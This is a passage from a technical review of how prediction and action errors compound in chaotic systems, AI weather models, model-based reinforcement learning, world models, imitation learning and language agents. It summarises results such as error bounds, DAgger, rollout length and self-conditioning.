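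A model can also have roughly the right statistics but respond wrongly to errors. Park and colleagues trained a generative model that matched the Lorenz distribution well, but its negative Lyapunov exponent was −11.8, compared with about −14.5 for the true system. Neither the one-step error nor the long-run distribution is enough to show how a model responds to a perturbation.

### Weather models without a butterfly effect

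Weather forecasting is a large-scale test of the same problem. AI weather models learn from decades of reconstructed weather and often match or beat forecasts based on physical equations. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) compared the AI model Pangu-Weather with ICON, a physics-based model. They ran each model five times from slightly different starting states and measured the variance of the winds across the runs.

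ICON and Pangu-Weather gave broadly similar results when the starting differences were as large as today's uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. Selz and Craig then made the differences a thousand times smaller. In ICON they grew extremely fast for the first few hours and then more slowly. In Pangu-Weather their variance only tripled in three days, and was then about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. Yet at that point the models were about equally accurate, with typical wind errors of 4.6 to 4.9 metres per second and Pangu-Weather slightly ahead. A forecaster would not have detected a problem from Pangu-Weather's accuracy, or from how little its forecasts changed after a small perturbation.

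ICON's behaviour also differs from that of the Lorenz equations, in which all sufficiently small errors grow at the same average rate. In the atmosphere, the smallest errors grow fastest because storms amplify them, and they then spread to larger scales. Each tenfold gain in accuracy therefore adds less forecast time than the one before. If the first gain added three days and each later gain added half as much as the one before, the total would stay below six days, however many gains followed. Many meteorologists reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this hard limit.

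Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, repeated the test on six AI models, again with a single starting date. ICON had a limit of 12 to 13 days at their chosen threshold. Pangu-Weather and Aurora had no limit, so better measurements would extend their forecasts indefinitely. Several others showed fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise. In two of them, the fast growth disappeared when the model ran on a CPU instead of a GPU. The noise was also spread evenly over the map rather than concentrated in areas of rain, and at small scales it stopped growing at least ten times below the level where real differences saturate. Matching the overall growth rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right dynamics.

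Probabilistic models, which produce a range of forecasts by design, only partly solve the problem. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four of them in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* and found that differences between forecasts extended to larger scales over time, as they should. But in the one model that began with very little spread at scales of around 400 km, that spread did not quickly grow to the expected level.

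Selz and Craig blame the training data, in which errors are far larger than the perturbations they tested. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also blame the data, but for missing detail. They trained twelve identical networks on versions of a simulated system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. In networks trained on every variable at short intervals, errors grew rapidly, as they do in the system itself. In a network trained on only the slow variables at long intervals, errors grew much more slowly, and the largest Lyapunov exponent was about one-eighth of the system's. That network still predicted the slow variables about seven times more accurately than the one trained on complete data, because it had learned the average effect of the fast variables without reproducing their rapidly growing errors.

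The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather. The version with 24-hour time steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect, while the 1-hour version had fast, butterfly-like error growth and was useful for only 2 days. The 1-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, so some of its lost accuracy probably comes from accumulated one-step errors rather than more realistic dynamics.

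Damping small errors can therefore improve a model's forecasts while making it less reliable as evidence about the atmosphere. The missing error growth probably matters little on average for everyday forecasts, because today's starting errors are too large for it to dominate. It matters more when researchers use a model to study predictability. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) adjusts the starting states of forecasts by GraphCast, another AI model, to test how long the forecasts can stay accurate. If GraphCast underestimates how fast small errors grow, accuracy beyond 30 days may reflect that flaw more than the predictability of the real atmosphere.

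### Different routes to the same goal

Comparing AI agents to chaotic systems is only an analogy, because no one has shown that the theorems on chaos apply to agents. Two runs of a coding agent might diverge at the first step, when one starts by writing tests and the other by editing a module. After a hundred steps their files could have little in common, and both runs could still pass. If we measured error as distance from a reference solution, one of them would seem to have accumulated a large error. It is better to judge the agent by how often its runs reach the goal, just as it is better to describe a chaotic system by its statistics once its exact path can no longer be predicted.

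A stable agent can also fail. If the agent that built a website in the wrong folder had used that same folder under every rewording of its instructions, its runs would have looked stable, but all of them would have failed.

The analogy fails when mistakes are permanent. A trajectory on the Lorenz attractor keeps returning to every region of it, so one detour doesn't affect the long-run averages, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a database can't return to its earlier state. Shadowing is also less reassuring for an agent, because the starting point is part of the task. If an agent misreads euros as dollars at step 1 and does everything else correctly, every invoice it sends is still wrong, because it has completed a slightly different task.

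## Prediction error in model-based reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much total reward as possible. A robot might earn a point for every step it stays upright. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of its environment, often called a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. To look further ahead, the agent feeds each predicted state back into the model, producing a chain of predictions called a rollout. The agent can compare the rollouts of several plans and act on the best one, or it can use rollouts as extra practice, which costs far less than practicing on a real robot and wearing it out.

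Each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction, including its error, as in a numerical solver. But the model's rule is learned from data, so its one-step error is unknown in states the data doesn't cover. A wrong rollout affects the world only if the agent acts on it.

### How fast rollout error can grow

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) bounds the error of a rollout for a fixed sequence of actions. The one-step error Δ is the largest distance between the model's next state and the true one, over all states and actions. The Lipschitz constant K is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. If outcomes are random, Δ and K use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution of outcomes into the other.

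Let E(n) be the distance between the predicted and true states after n steps. The proof compares both with a third state, the one the model would predict if it started from the true state:

1. The model's predictions from the predicted state and from the true state are at most K·E(n) apart.
2. The model's prediction from the true state is at most Δ away from the true next state.
3. So E(n+1) ≤ K·E(n) + Δ.

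Since E(0) is zero, this gives

E(n) ≤ Δ(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

This is the recurrence for errors with a size, where K is the amplification factor and Δ is the new error. We can also use it to find how accurate each step must be. Suppose a robot's planner needs its final predicted position to be within 5 cm of the truth. The table gives the largest one-step error for which the bound guarantees this.

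| Steps in the rollout | K = 0.9 | K = 1 | K = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 mm | 5 mm | 3.1 mm |
| 50 | 5.0 mm | 1 mm | 0.04 mm |
| 100 | 5.0 mm | 0.5 mm | 0.0004 mm |

When K = 0.9, a one-step error of 5 mm is small enough for a rollout of any length. When K = 1.1, extending the rollout from 50 steps to 100 requires a one-step error nearly 120 times smaller. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) gives a similar bound that also includes error in the starting state. At K = 1.1, a starting error of 10Δ adds about as much to the bound over a long rollout as all the later prediction errors combined.

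The proof still works if the model and the environment swap roles, so K can be the smaller of their two Lipschitz constants. Suppose the environment halves a position x at each step and adds a small ripple, 0.001·sin(10,000x). The ripple raises the environment's Lipschitz constant to about 10. A model that omits the ripple has a constant of 0.5 and a one-step error of at most 0.001, so its total error never exceeds 0.002. A model can therefore predict well even if it is smoother than the environment, as Pangu-Weather did without reproducing the butterfly effect.

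Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how the environment affects the growth of prediction error. They simulated systems with three variables and varied a parameter ρ, where deviations eventually fade if ρ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. They trained neural networks on 100 trajectories from each system and tested them on another 100. In stable systems, the rollout error soon levelled off, at a higher level when ρ was close to 1. When ρ was above 1, the error grew too fast to plot. Extra noise raised the error without making it grow faster. Increasing the number of variables from 3 to 81 made little difference as long as the system stayed about as stable. The type of network affected the error less than the system did, and the best type varied from one simulated robot to another.

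An error that levels off can still be large. In the three-variable systems, a model that always predicted zero did about as well as the neural networks. Lambert and colleagues found that in many of the simulations, the error stopped growing only once the predictions were useless for control. Errors in chaotic systems saturate similarly.

### Errors in the total reward

A planner needs plans' total rewards to rank them, but it doesn't always need the exact future state. The simulation lemma, another classic result, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the error in the predicted total rewards. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a version for a task of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.

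Here the one-step error ε is a total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to any event. If the model knows the rewards exactly, the argument is short:

1. Each step adds at most ε to the difference between the two distributions of states, and the existing difference can't grow. After t steps it is at most tε.
2. The expected reward at that point is therefore wrong by at most tε.
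3. Adding this up over all H steps gives

error in total reward ≤ ε·H(H−1)/2

With ε = 0.001, the predicted total is wrong by at most 5 points out of a possible 100 in a 100-step task, and by at most 500 out of 1,000 in a 1,000-step task.

This quadratic growth doesn't contradict the exponential growth at K = 1.1, because the two results use different measures of one-step error. Total variation measures how often the model and the environment disagree, regardless of how far apart their states are. Applying the same step to two distributions never increases the total variation between them, so its amplification factor is at most 1 even in a chaotic system. Total variation itself also can't exceed 1, the value it takes when the model is always wrong.

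The disadvantage of total variation is that it ignores how close a wrong prediction is to the truth. If a model places a robot 1 mm from its true position at every step, the prediction never matches the truth, so ε is 1 and the simulation lemma guarantees nothing about the total reward. The Lipschitz bound would be far more useful for this model if K is not much above 1.

Lobel and Parr tighten the lemma's bound by tracking how much probability the model and the environment still share after each step. After t steps, the shared probability is at least (1 − ε)^t, the same formula as in LeCun's argument about long texts. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lowers the bound from 500 points to 368. No smaller bound is possible in general, because the error reaches this one when the model has probability ε at each step of entering a state that earns nothing and has no exit.

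*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that choose between candidate actions and score the final result from 0 to 1. The simulated steps contribute an error of at most Hε, capped at 1, so with a one-step error of 1%, the bound reaches 1 after 100 steps and no longer guarantees anything. Predicting the final score directly removes H from the bound because it requires no rollout. But the direct prediction has its own error, which could well be larger for longer tasks.

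### Which errors training reduces

In theory, model-based methods accumulate error no faster than many model-free ones, which learn without predicting future states, but in practice they have a reputation for being much worse. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that this is partly due to the usual training loss, the quantity minimised during training.

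The simulation lemma is useful only when the model's total-variation error is small. A model can achieve this if it assigns a probability to every possible next state and is trained to raise the probability of the states that actually followed. Most deep-learning models instead predict a single next state and are trained to reduce its squared distance from the true one. That distance can be small even when the total-variation error is large.

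For example, suppose a ball hits a post and bounces left or right with equal probability. The squared error is lowest for a prediction halfway between, which puts the ball inside the post. The next prediction starts from this impossible state, which never appeared in the training data. Jiang cites 2017 work by Erik Talvitie in which models trained on raw pixels easily produced such states. Squared error is a reasonable choice when the expected reward changes smoothly with the state, as in standard linear control problems, because a prediction close to the true state then leads to nearly the right total reward.

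Another option is to score the model only on the rewards it predicts over several steps, not on its predicted states. Researchers informally call this the MuZero loss, after a DeepMind game-playing program that also trains on other targets. Jiang constructs a case in which this loss fails. The first step leads at random to state A or state C. Moving left earns 1 point in A and nothing in C, while moving right does the reverse, so an agent that checks its state can always earn 1. In a false model of this environment, the first step always leads to a state B, where either move earns half a point. On data from random moves, the false model's average loss is 1/4, compared with 1/2 for the true model, because predicting the average reward is safer than guessing between A and C. An agent planning with the false model would have no reason to check its state.

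Even a model that gives accurate probabilities can be a poor basis for choosing actions. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cites evidence that the probability a model gives to the correct next state need not correlate with the performance of an agent using the model.

### Shorter chains of predictions

To reduce compounding error, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, trained a separate function for each number of steps ahead. To predict eight steps ahead, the eighth function takes the real starting state and all eight actions, so no predicted state becomes an input. In three standard control tasks, agents that used this model to look up to eight steps ahead did at least as well as agents that used a one-step model, averaged over 100 runs. The method needs one function for each step of lookahead, but total running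 time less than doubled in the experiments.

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) kept the one-step model but started each rollout from a real recorded state and ran it for only a few steps. Their method, MBPO, can cover a 1,000-step task with many short rollouts that start at different points along it. Their first bound implied that the best rollout length was zero, meaning that the agent shouldn't use the model at all. This bound assumed that the model would become much less accurate as the agent's behaviour moved away from the recorded data. They measured this loss of accuracy and found that it was smaller for models trained on more data. A revised bound that takes this into account favours short rollouts if the model is accurate enough.

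On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, MBPO did best when the rollout length gradually increased from 1 step to 15. Using only one-step rollouts still gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

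### Planners that find the model's mistakes

The Lipschitz bound and the simulation lemma assume that the one-step error is small in every state, but a test on recorded data measures only the average error over the recorded states. A planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, and a plan can rank highest because the model overestimates its reward. Researchers call this model exploitation.

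A planner can overrate the plan it chooses even if the model's errors are random. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's error for each follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The plan with the highest prediction will be overrated by about 32 points on average. With only 10 plans, the figure is about 15, so comparing more plans makes the prediction for the chosen one less reliable. Systematic errors are worse, because a good optimiser will probably find the same error every time, such as a model wrongly letting a robot gain speed by scraping along the floor.

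A common defence is to train an ensemble of models on different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to differ where data is scarce, so this disagreement is a rough measure of uncertainty. Janner and colleagues combined an ensemble with short rollouts and found little sign of exploitation. On Hopper, predicted and real rewards were highly correlated, and across all their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real reward. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on their method, MBPO, by adapting the rollouts to where the model is reliable. Other methods subtract a penalty from the predicted reward where the ensemble's predictions differ.

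Heavy penalties can stop an agent from finding better options. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two options, only one of which appears in the data. With a large enough penalty, the agent never tries the unknown option, however good it is. The paper's own agent, which had no penalty, tried the unknown option briefly and switched to it if it was better.

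The full method, NEUBAY, learns from recorded data alone and uses much longer rollouts than MBPO. It trains 100 models and ends a rollout when their disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the recorded data. In most tasks, a quarter of the rollouts reached at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. A stricter limit on disagreement shortened the rollouts and lowered the average score on 12 simulated-robot datasets from 80.1 to 22.5.

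Short rollouts did badly because they rely heavily on the agent's estimate of all the reward still to come after the rollout ends. That estimate is often too high, since the agent favours actions whose value it has overestimated. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before, the estimate has 95% of its full weight after a 5-step rollout but only 5% after a 300-step one. Long rollouts replace most of the estimate with rewards that the model predicts step by step.

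The models also needed layer normalisation, a standard technique that limited how far the predicted state could move in one step. Without it, predicted states in one test began to diverge after about ten steps.

NEUBAY's results show that rollout length has no fixed limit. A 300-step rollout through familiar states may be more accurate than a 10-step rollout that leaves them. The results don't show that long rollouts are always better. The best competing method averaged 83.6 on the same 12 datasets, and on a set of maze tasks NEUBAY scored 28.8 against 64.9.

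### Drift in video and latent models

Many newer world models predict video, or a compressed description of the scene called a latent state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still lists compounding prediction errors among their problems. *Nano World Models* (2026) gave a model four real frames from the video game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* and had it generate the next 46, one at a time. The layout of the scene and the camera's motion stayed roughly right, while weapons and surface textures gradually went wrong. Using more computation to refine each frame reduced the error throughout the rollout.

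Part of the drift comes from how these models learn. The standard method, teacher forcing, trains a model to continue real video, but in use the model has to continue its own imperfect video. A newer method, Self Forcing, trains the model on video it generated. *Rolling Forcing* (2025) reports that severe error accumulation still occurs once the video runs past the length used in training. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) notes that colour shifts and blurring can persist even after training has removed the mismatch between training and use, so unfamiliar inputs can't be the only cause. *Next Forcing* (2026) instead trains the model to predict several upcoming stretches of video, much as the 2019 multi-step model predicted several steps ahead.

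Predicting in a latent space can slow the drift. In *SkyJEPA* (2026), a study of four-rotor drones, rollout error grew more slowly in a latent model than in one that predicted the drone's physical state directly. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) trains the decoder, which turns latent states back into observations, on the states that rollouts reach. The latent states still drifted far from those seen near real observations, but the decoder produced more accurate observations from them. The distance a latent state has drifted therefore does not reliably measure how wrong its predictions are.

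A model that generates convincing video can also be useless for planning. When *Nano World Models* tested models on pushing a T-shaped block to a target, two had learned to almost ignore the agent's actions, and planning with them failed completely. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) argues that the term "compounding error" obscures which kind of error grows. A rollout may show smooth, plausible motion and still get friction or contact wrong, which matters a great deal when a robot has to push something.

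### Replanning from real observations

Many robots avoid relying on long rollouts by replanning. The robot plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action or first few actions, observes where it is and plans again. If K is 1.1 and the one-step error is 1 mm, the error bound for a 100-step rollout is about 138 metres. If the robot observes its position exactly every ten steps, each new rollout starts with no error, and the bound never exceeds 16 mm.

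Replanning corrects the robot's beliefs about the world but doesn't undo the effects of its past actions. If a bad prediction causes the robot to drop a glass, its next observation will accurately show a broken glass. The robot may also notice a danger too late to avoid it. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that a short rollout can be useful without showing that a plan is safe in the long run, because the harm may occur after the steps the rollout covers.

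None of these experiments tested language agents, but the same distinction applies to them. A coding agent that reads the output of each command constantly replans, so error growth in an unchecked rollout describes its whole run poorly. It better describes a long script that the agent writes in one go and runs without looking at the intermediate results. The agent that built a website in the wrong folder could have prevented the problem by printing the current folder's name at step 3. By step 23, the same command would have corrected the agent's belief but left the pages in the wrong place.

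One advantage of the simulation lemma for software is that it measures prediction error in total variation, which requires no distance between two versions of a project. But total variation would count a predicted error message with one wrong word as a complete miss, so ε could be close to 1. Predicting only which tests pass would be easier, but the lemma would then apply only if those results contained everything that affects the next step, which they rarely do.

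Model exploitation probably carries over more directly, since it can occur whenever an agent chooses between options using imperfect scores. A language agent that drafts ten plans and picks the one it rates highest will tend to pick a plan it has overrated. The agent may discover the mistake at the next test, while it is still easy to fix, unless it has already done something it can't undo.

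## Compounding error in policies learned by imitation

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In imitation learning, a computer learns a policy from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats the recordings as ordinary training data, with the state the expert saw as the input and the action the expert took as the correct output. Language models start out in much the same way, learning to predict the next token of text that people wrote.

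A policy's actions determine which states come next, whereas a learned world model only predicts states. For example, a policy might learn to drive by imitating recordings of a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from the edge. If the policy steers slightly wrong, it moves towards states for which it has little training data, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

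*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports compounding error in Super Tux Kart, a racing game. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. Training on more laps of expert driving didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the learned policy had no examples of what to do when pressed against one and often got stuck there.

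### From quadratic to linear growth

Suppose the copied policy chooses the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, and each step of the task costs between 0 and 1. An earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell proves that over T steps, the copy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The argument is short:

1. Until its first mistake, the copy visits the same states as the expert. The chance that it makes a mistake at some point in the run is therefore at most Tε.
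2. After that, the copy may be in unfamiliar states, so it could pay the full cost at every remaining step, which adds at most T.
3. The expected extra cost is at most Tε × T = T²ε.

With ε = 0.0001, the bound is 1 for a 100-step task and 100 for a 1,000-step task. The error bound in the simulation lemma for learned models also grows quadratically with task length, for the same reason.

Real errors can grow this way too. Suppose a model has to repeat the previous symbol in a string of zeros and ones, and gets it wrong 1% of the time. If it is always given the correct previous symbol, it averages one mistake per 100 symbols. If it is given its own previous output instead, each slip makes all later symbols wrong until another slip reverses it. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote then gives about 29 mistakes over 100 symbols.

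Their own method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain and repeat.

The bound becomes roughly uTε, where ε is the learner's error rate in the states it visits itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the proof, the expert first controls the whole run, and then the learner takes over one more step at a time. Each handover adds at most u to the total cost, and only when the learner makes a mistake at that step.

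If u is 3 and ε is still 0.0001, the bound for 1,000 steps is 0.3 instead of 100. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u is about T and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger therefore helps most when the expert can recover from a mistake with little added loss.

After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off the track. The improvement was much smaller in a handwriting task, where DAgger raised character accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The model in that task read each word letter by letter, and an error could carry forward only through its guess at the previous letter.

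### When the length of the task stops mattering

DAgger needs an expert who is available to label new states, which can be expensive. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that ordinary behaviour cloning can sometimes do just as well. They analyse the log loss, the standard training loss for language models, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the action the expert took. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the learner's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

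8R·ln(2N/δ)/n

where R is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of policies the learner chooses between, n is the number of complete demonstrations, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The number of steps doesn't appear.

In a simplified version of the argument, the learner chooses from a million policies and keeps one that agrees with the expert throughout 1,000 demonstrations. A policy that would depart from the expert in 2% of runs has a 0.98^1,000 chance of passing this test, or about 2 in a billion. Even with a million such policies, the chance that any of them passes is below 0.2%. The chosen policy therefore almost certainly matches the expert from start to finish in more than 98% of runs, whether a run has 10 steps or 10,000.

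This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which assumes the error rate per step stays fixed as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from.

The result requires that one of the available policies match the expert exactly and that the policy use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does, since otherwise a longer task means more to learn. If the task gives up to 1 point per step instead of a fixed total, R equals T and the shortfall can grow linearly with T. In that case, no method can do better in general, even one that queries the expert as DAgger does. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² again. If no available policy matches the expert, a fixed error rate per step can again cause a shortfall that grows with the length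 of the task.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training one network to copy another of the same design, so that an exact match was possible. They scaled the rewards so that the total stayed the same at every length. In a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's shortfall in reward didn't grow as the task went from 50 steps to 500. It did grow when a small language model had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to longer bracket sequences requiring a more complex policy. Many long software tasks are probably more like the brackets than the walking robot, where the task stays much the same throughout.

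### Two systems that look the same

The analysis of discrete actions relies on counting the runs in which the learned policy matches the expert exactly. A continuous action, such as a steering angle, almost never matches exactly, so nearly every run would count as a failure. With continuous actions, performance depends instead on whether small errors grow.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors in policies learned by imitation can grow exponentially even under conditions that look safe. In their examples, disturbances fade exponentially both when the system runs without control and when the expert controls it. Yet for any method that learns a smooth, simple policy from demonstrations alone, there is a system on which the policy's error when it runs for T steps exceeds the best achievable error on the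 expert's states by a factor proportional to at least 1.05^T, up to a ceiling. The value of 1.05^T is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations can't tell apart. In one version, the state has two parts, x and z, and the expert keeps x at zero with an action u:

System A: x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + 0.75z(t) + u(t)

System B: x(t+1) = −0.875x(t) + 0.75z(t) + u(t)

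Without control, both systems settle at zero. In A, x alone would grow by half at each step, but a positive x also pushes z below zero, and z then pulls x back.

In the demonstrations, x starts at zero and the expert applies u = −0.75z, which cancels the effect of z. So x stays at zero, and the recordings from A and B are identical. A learner that copies this response removes the effect that kept x under control in A. It must also respond to x in some way, so its full policy is u = −0.75z + kx, but the demonstrations contain no information about k. At each step, this policy multiplies x by 1.5 + k in system A and by k − 0.875 in system B.

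| Choice of k | Factor in system A | Factor in system B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (the expert's choice in A) | 0 | −2.375 |
| 0.875 (the expert's choice in B) | 2.375 | 0 |
| 0 (no response to x) | 1.5 | −0.875 |
| −0.3125 (the best compromise) | 1.1875 | −1.1875 |

No value of k makes errors shrink in both systems. Even with the best compromise, an error in x grows about 31-fold in 20 steps. Such an error is hard to avoid because the full construction sometimes starts the run in a region where the right action follows a complicated curve, which the learner can only approximate. Ignoring z would be safer, but then the learner would no longer be copying the expert.

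This is a worst case. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested also has continuous actions, but its error didn't grow with the length of the run.

The theorem also covers only policies that are smooth, depend only on the current state, and add the same randomness in every state. A policy with memory could use the change in x over a step to identify which system it is in and select k accordingly. Diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually refining random noise, can vary their randomness between states. They did better than ordinary behaviour cloning when Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their hard system. Ordinary behaviour cloning's error when deployed rose during training, even as its loss on held-out demonstrations fell.

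More varied demonstrations also help, because any that start with x slightly above or below zero reveal the right k. But if errors grow when the system runs without control, and the state has enough dimensions, no method that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations can keep errors from growing exponentially in the worst case.

### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

Many robots carry out several actions in a row (an action chunk) before observing the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially if disturbances fade without control. The policy doesn't react to its own errors during a chunk, so the system has time to damp them. With long enough chunks, the policy's error when deployed stays within a constant multiple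 of its error on the demonstrations, however long the run.

Replanning from a real observation helps only if the policy responds to that observation correctly. In a simulated task where a robot hangs up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate, but predicting several actions and carrying out only the first didn't have the same effect. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback, chunking severely hurt performance.

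For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. They add random disturbances to some of the expert's actions but record the actions the expert intended. The recordings therefore show how the expert corrects small errors. Under smoothness conditions, the bound on the learned policy's error when deployed grows only linearly with the length of the run. On HalfCheetah, this method worked about as well as DAgger and didn't require running the learned policy to collect data. Recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones made the policy much worse.

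With the added noise, the learner learns to recover only from small errors near the expert's usual path. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is enough if the learner follows the expert closely, because it then stays near that path.

### Small training updates with large effects

Training may not settle on a good policy even when one is available. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to copy an expert on a simulated two-legged walker, using 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. The loss on single actions fell smoothly, but the total reward over a full run swung sharply, sometimes from one training update to the next.

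They traced the swings to the randomness of training, in which each update uses a small random batch of data. Each update barely changes any one action, but the walker's motion can amplify the change until the walker falls. Neither unlimited new demonstrations nor different network designs stopped the swings. Larger batches and smaller updates did but slowed training.

A cheaper remedy was to keep a running average of the network's weights:

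new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × current weights

where γ is a small number. The random parts of successive updates partly cancel in the average. This reduced the swings in every setup that Block and colleagues tried, and never lowered performance.

They also ran smaller experiments on language models. Versions of a model trained on children's stories, saved after nearly the same number of updates, continued the same opening differently. In one continuation, a boy and a dog shared a ball, and in another the ball rolled into a pit. Neither ending is wrong, so this shows sensitivity rather than accumulated error. For agents, though, the walker results are a reason to avoid choosing between versions of a model by their one-step loss, or judging a training method by one version's score on long tasks.

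### Which theorem is closest to language agents?

Language agents fit the setting of the log-loss theorem in several ways. They produce discrete tokens, learn by minimizing log loss, and use the same parameters at every step. When a task is graded pass or fail, the maximum total reward is also fixed, however long the task takes.

The condition that the learner can match the expert exactly is much less realistic. A programmer may act on a conversation with a colleague that isn't in the recording, so even a perfect learner couldn't always predict the next action. The theorem also assumes that the agent will face the same mix of tasks as in the demonstrations. Developers often want agents to do new tasks, and complete recordings of week-long projects are scarce. Finally, the theorem allows for a small excess in the log loss of a whole run, but a fixed excess on every token adds up as the run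 gets longer.

The exponential theorem doesn't apply directly to language agents, because it depends on smooth policies and continuous actions. But demonstrations can also fail to reveal the right correction when actions are discrete. Suppose a payment command times out. Running it again is safe in one company's system but charges the customer twice in another's. Recordings in which the command always works can't show whether a retry is safe. Unlike the simple policies in the theorem, a language agent can remember earlier steps, read the documentation or check the account before it tries again.

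The older bound of uTε may be the most useful guide, since it separates how often an agent makes mistakes (ε) from how much work each one takes to repair (u). The agent that built a website in the wrong folder had more to repair with every page it wrote. For an agent that deletes the only copy of a database, u could equal the value of the whole task.

Action chunks probably carry over least well. They work when errors fade without intervention, but a bug in a codebase usually stays until someone fixes it.

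Developers also train language agents with reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises on its own runs, so its training includes the states that follow its own mistakes. In the kart and Mario experiments, the policies learned to recover only after training on such states. But DAgger had an expert to supply the right action in every state, whereas reinforcement learning may provide only a score at the end of the run. The agent can learn to recover from that score only if some runs recover. If every run that enters the wrong folder fails, the agent may learn to avoid the folder but not what to do after entering it.

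## Experiments that score or corrupt individual steps

An agent may fail more often late in a task for at least three reasons. The later steps may be harder. Its context, the text the model reads before each action, may have become too long to use reliably. Or its earlier mistakes may make new ones more likely, as happened to the kart that had learned only from good driving. Researchers can rarely separate these causes by studying recorded runs, because agents both make more errors and fail more often on harder tasks. They therefore build artificial tasks in which every step is easy and a program can score each one. They can then change the record of earlier steps and see how the agent does on later ones.

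### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model doesn't have to plan, because the task supplies each word, and it doesn't need outside knowledge, because the dictionary stays in its context. Models made almost no errors when they did only the lookups or only the additions.

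The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3, two families of freely downloadable models, in sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet within 15 turns even the best had a more than 50% chance of having made a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, well above the rate on the first turn.

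The accuracy of individual turns also fell during the run. As with step accuracy, a correct addition to a wrong total counts as right. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong answers, then scored turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate than on turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with over 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy in this test. But even their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This is probably because language models learn to continue text plausibly, and another error is a plausible way to continue a list full of errors.

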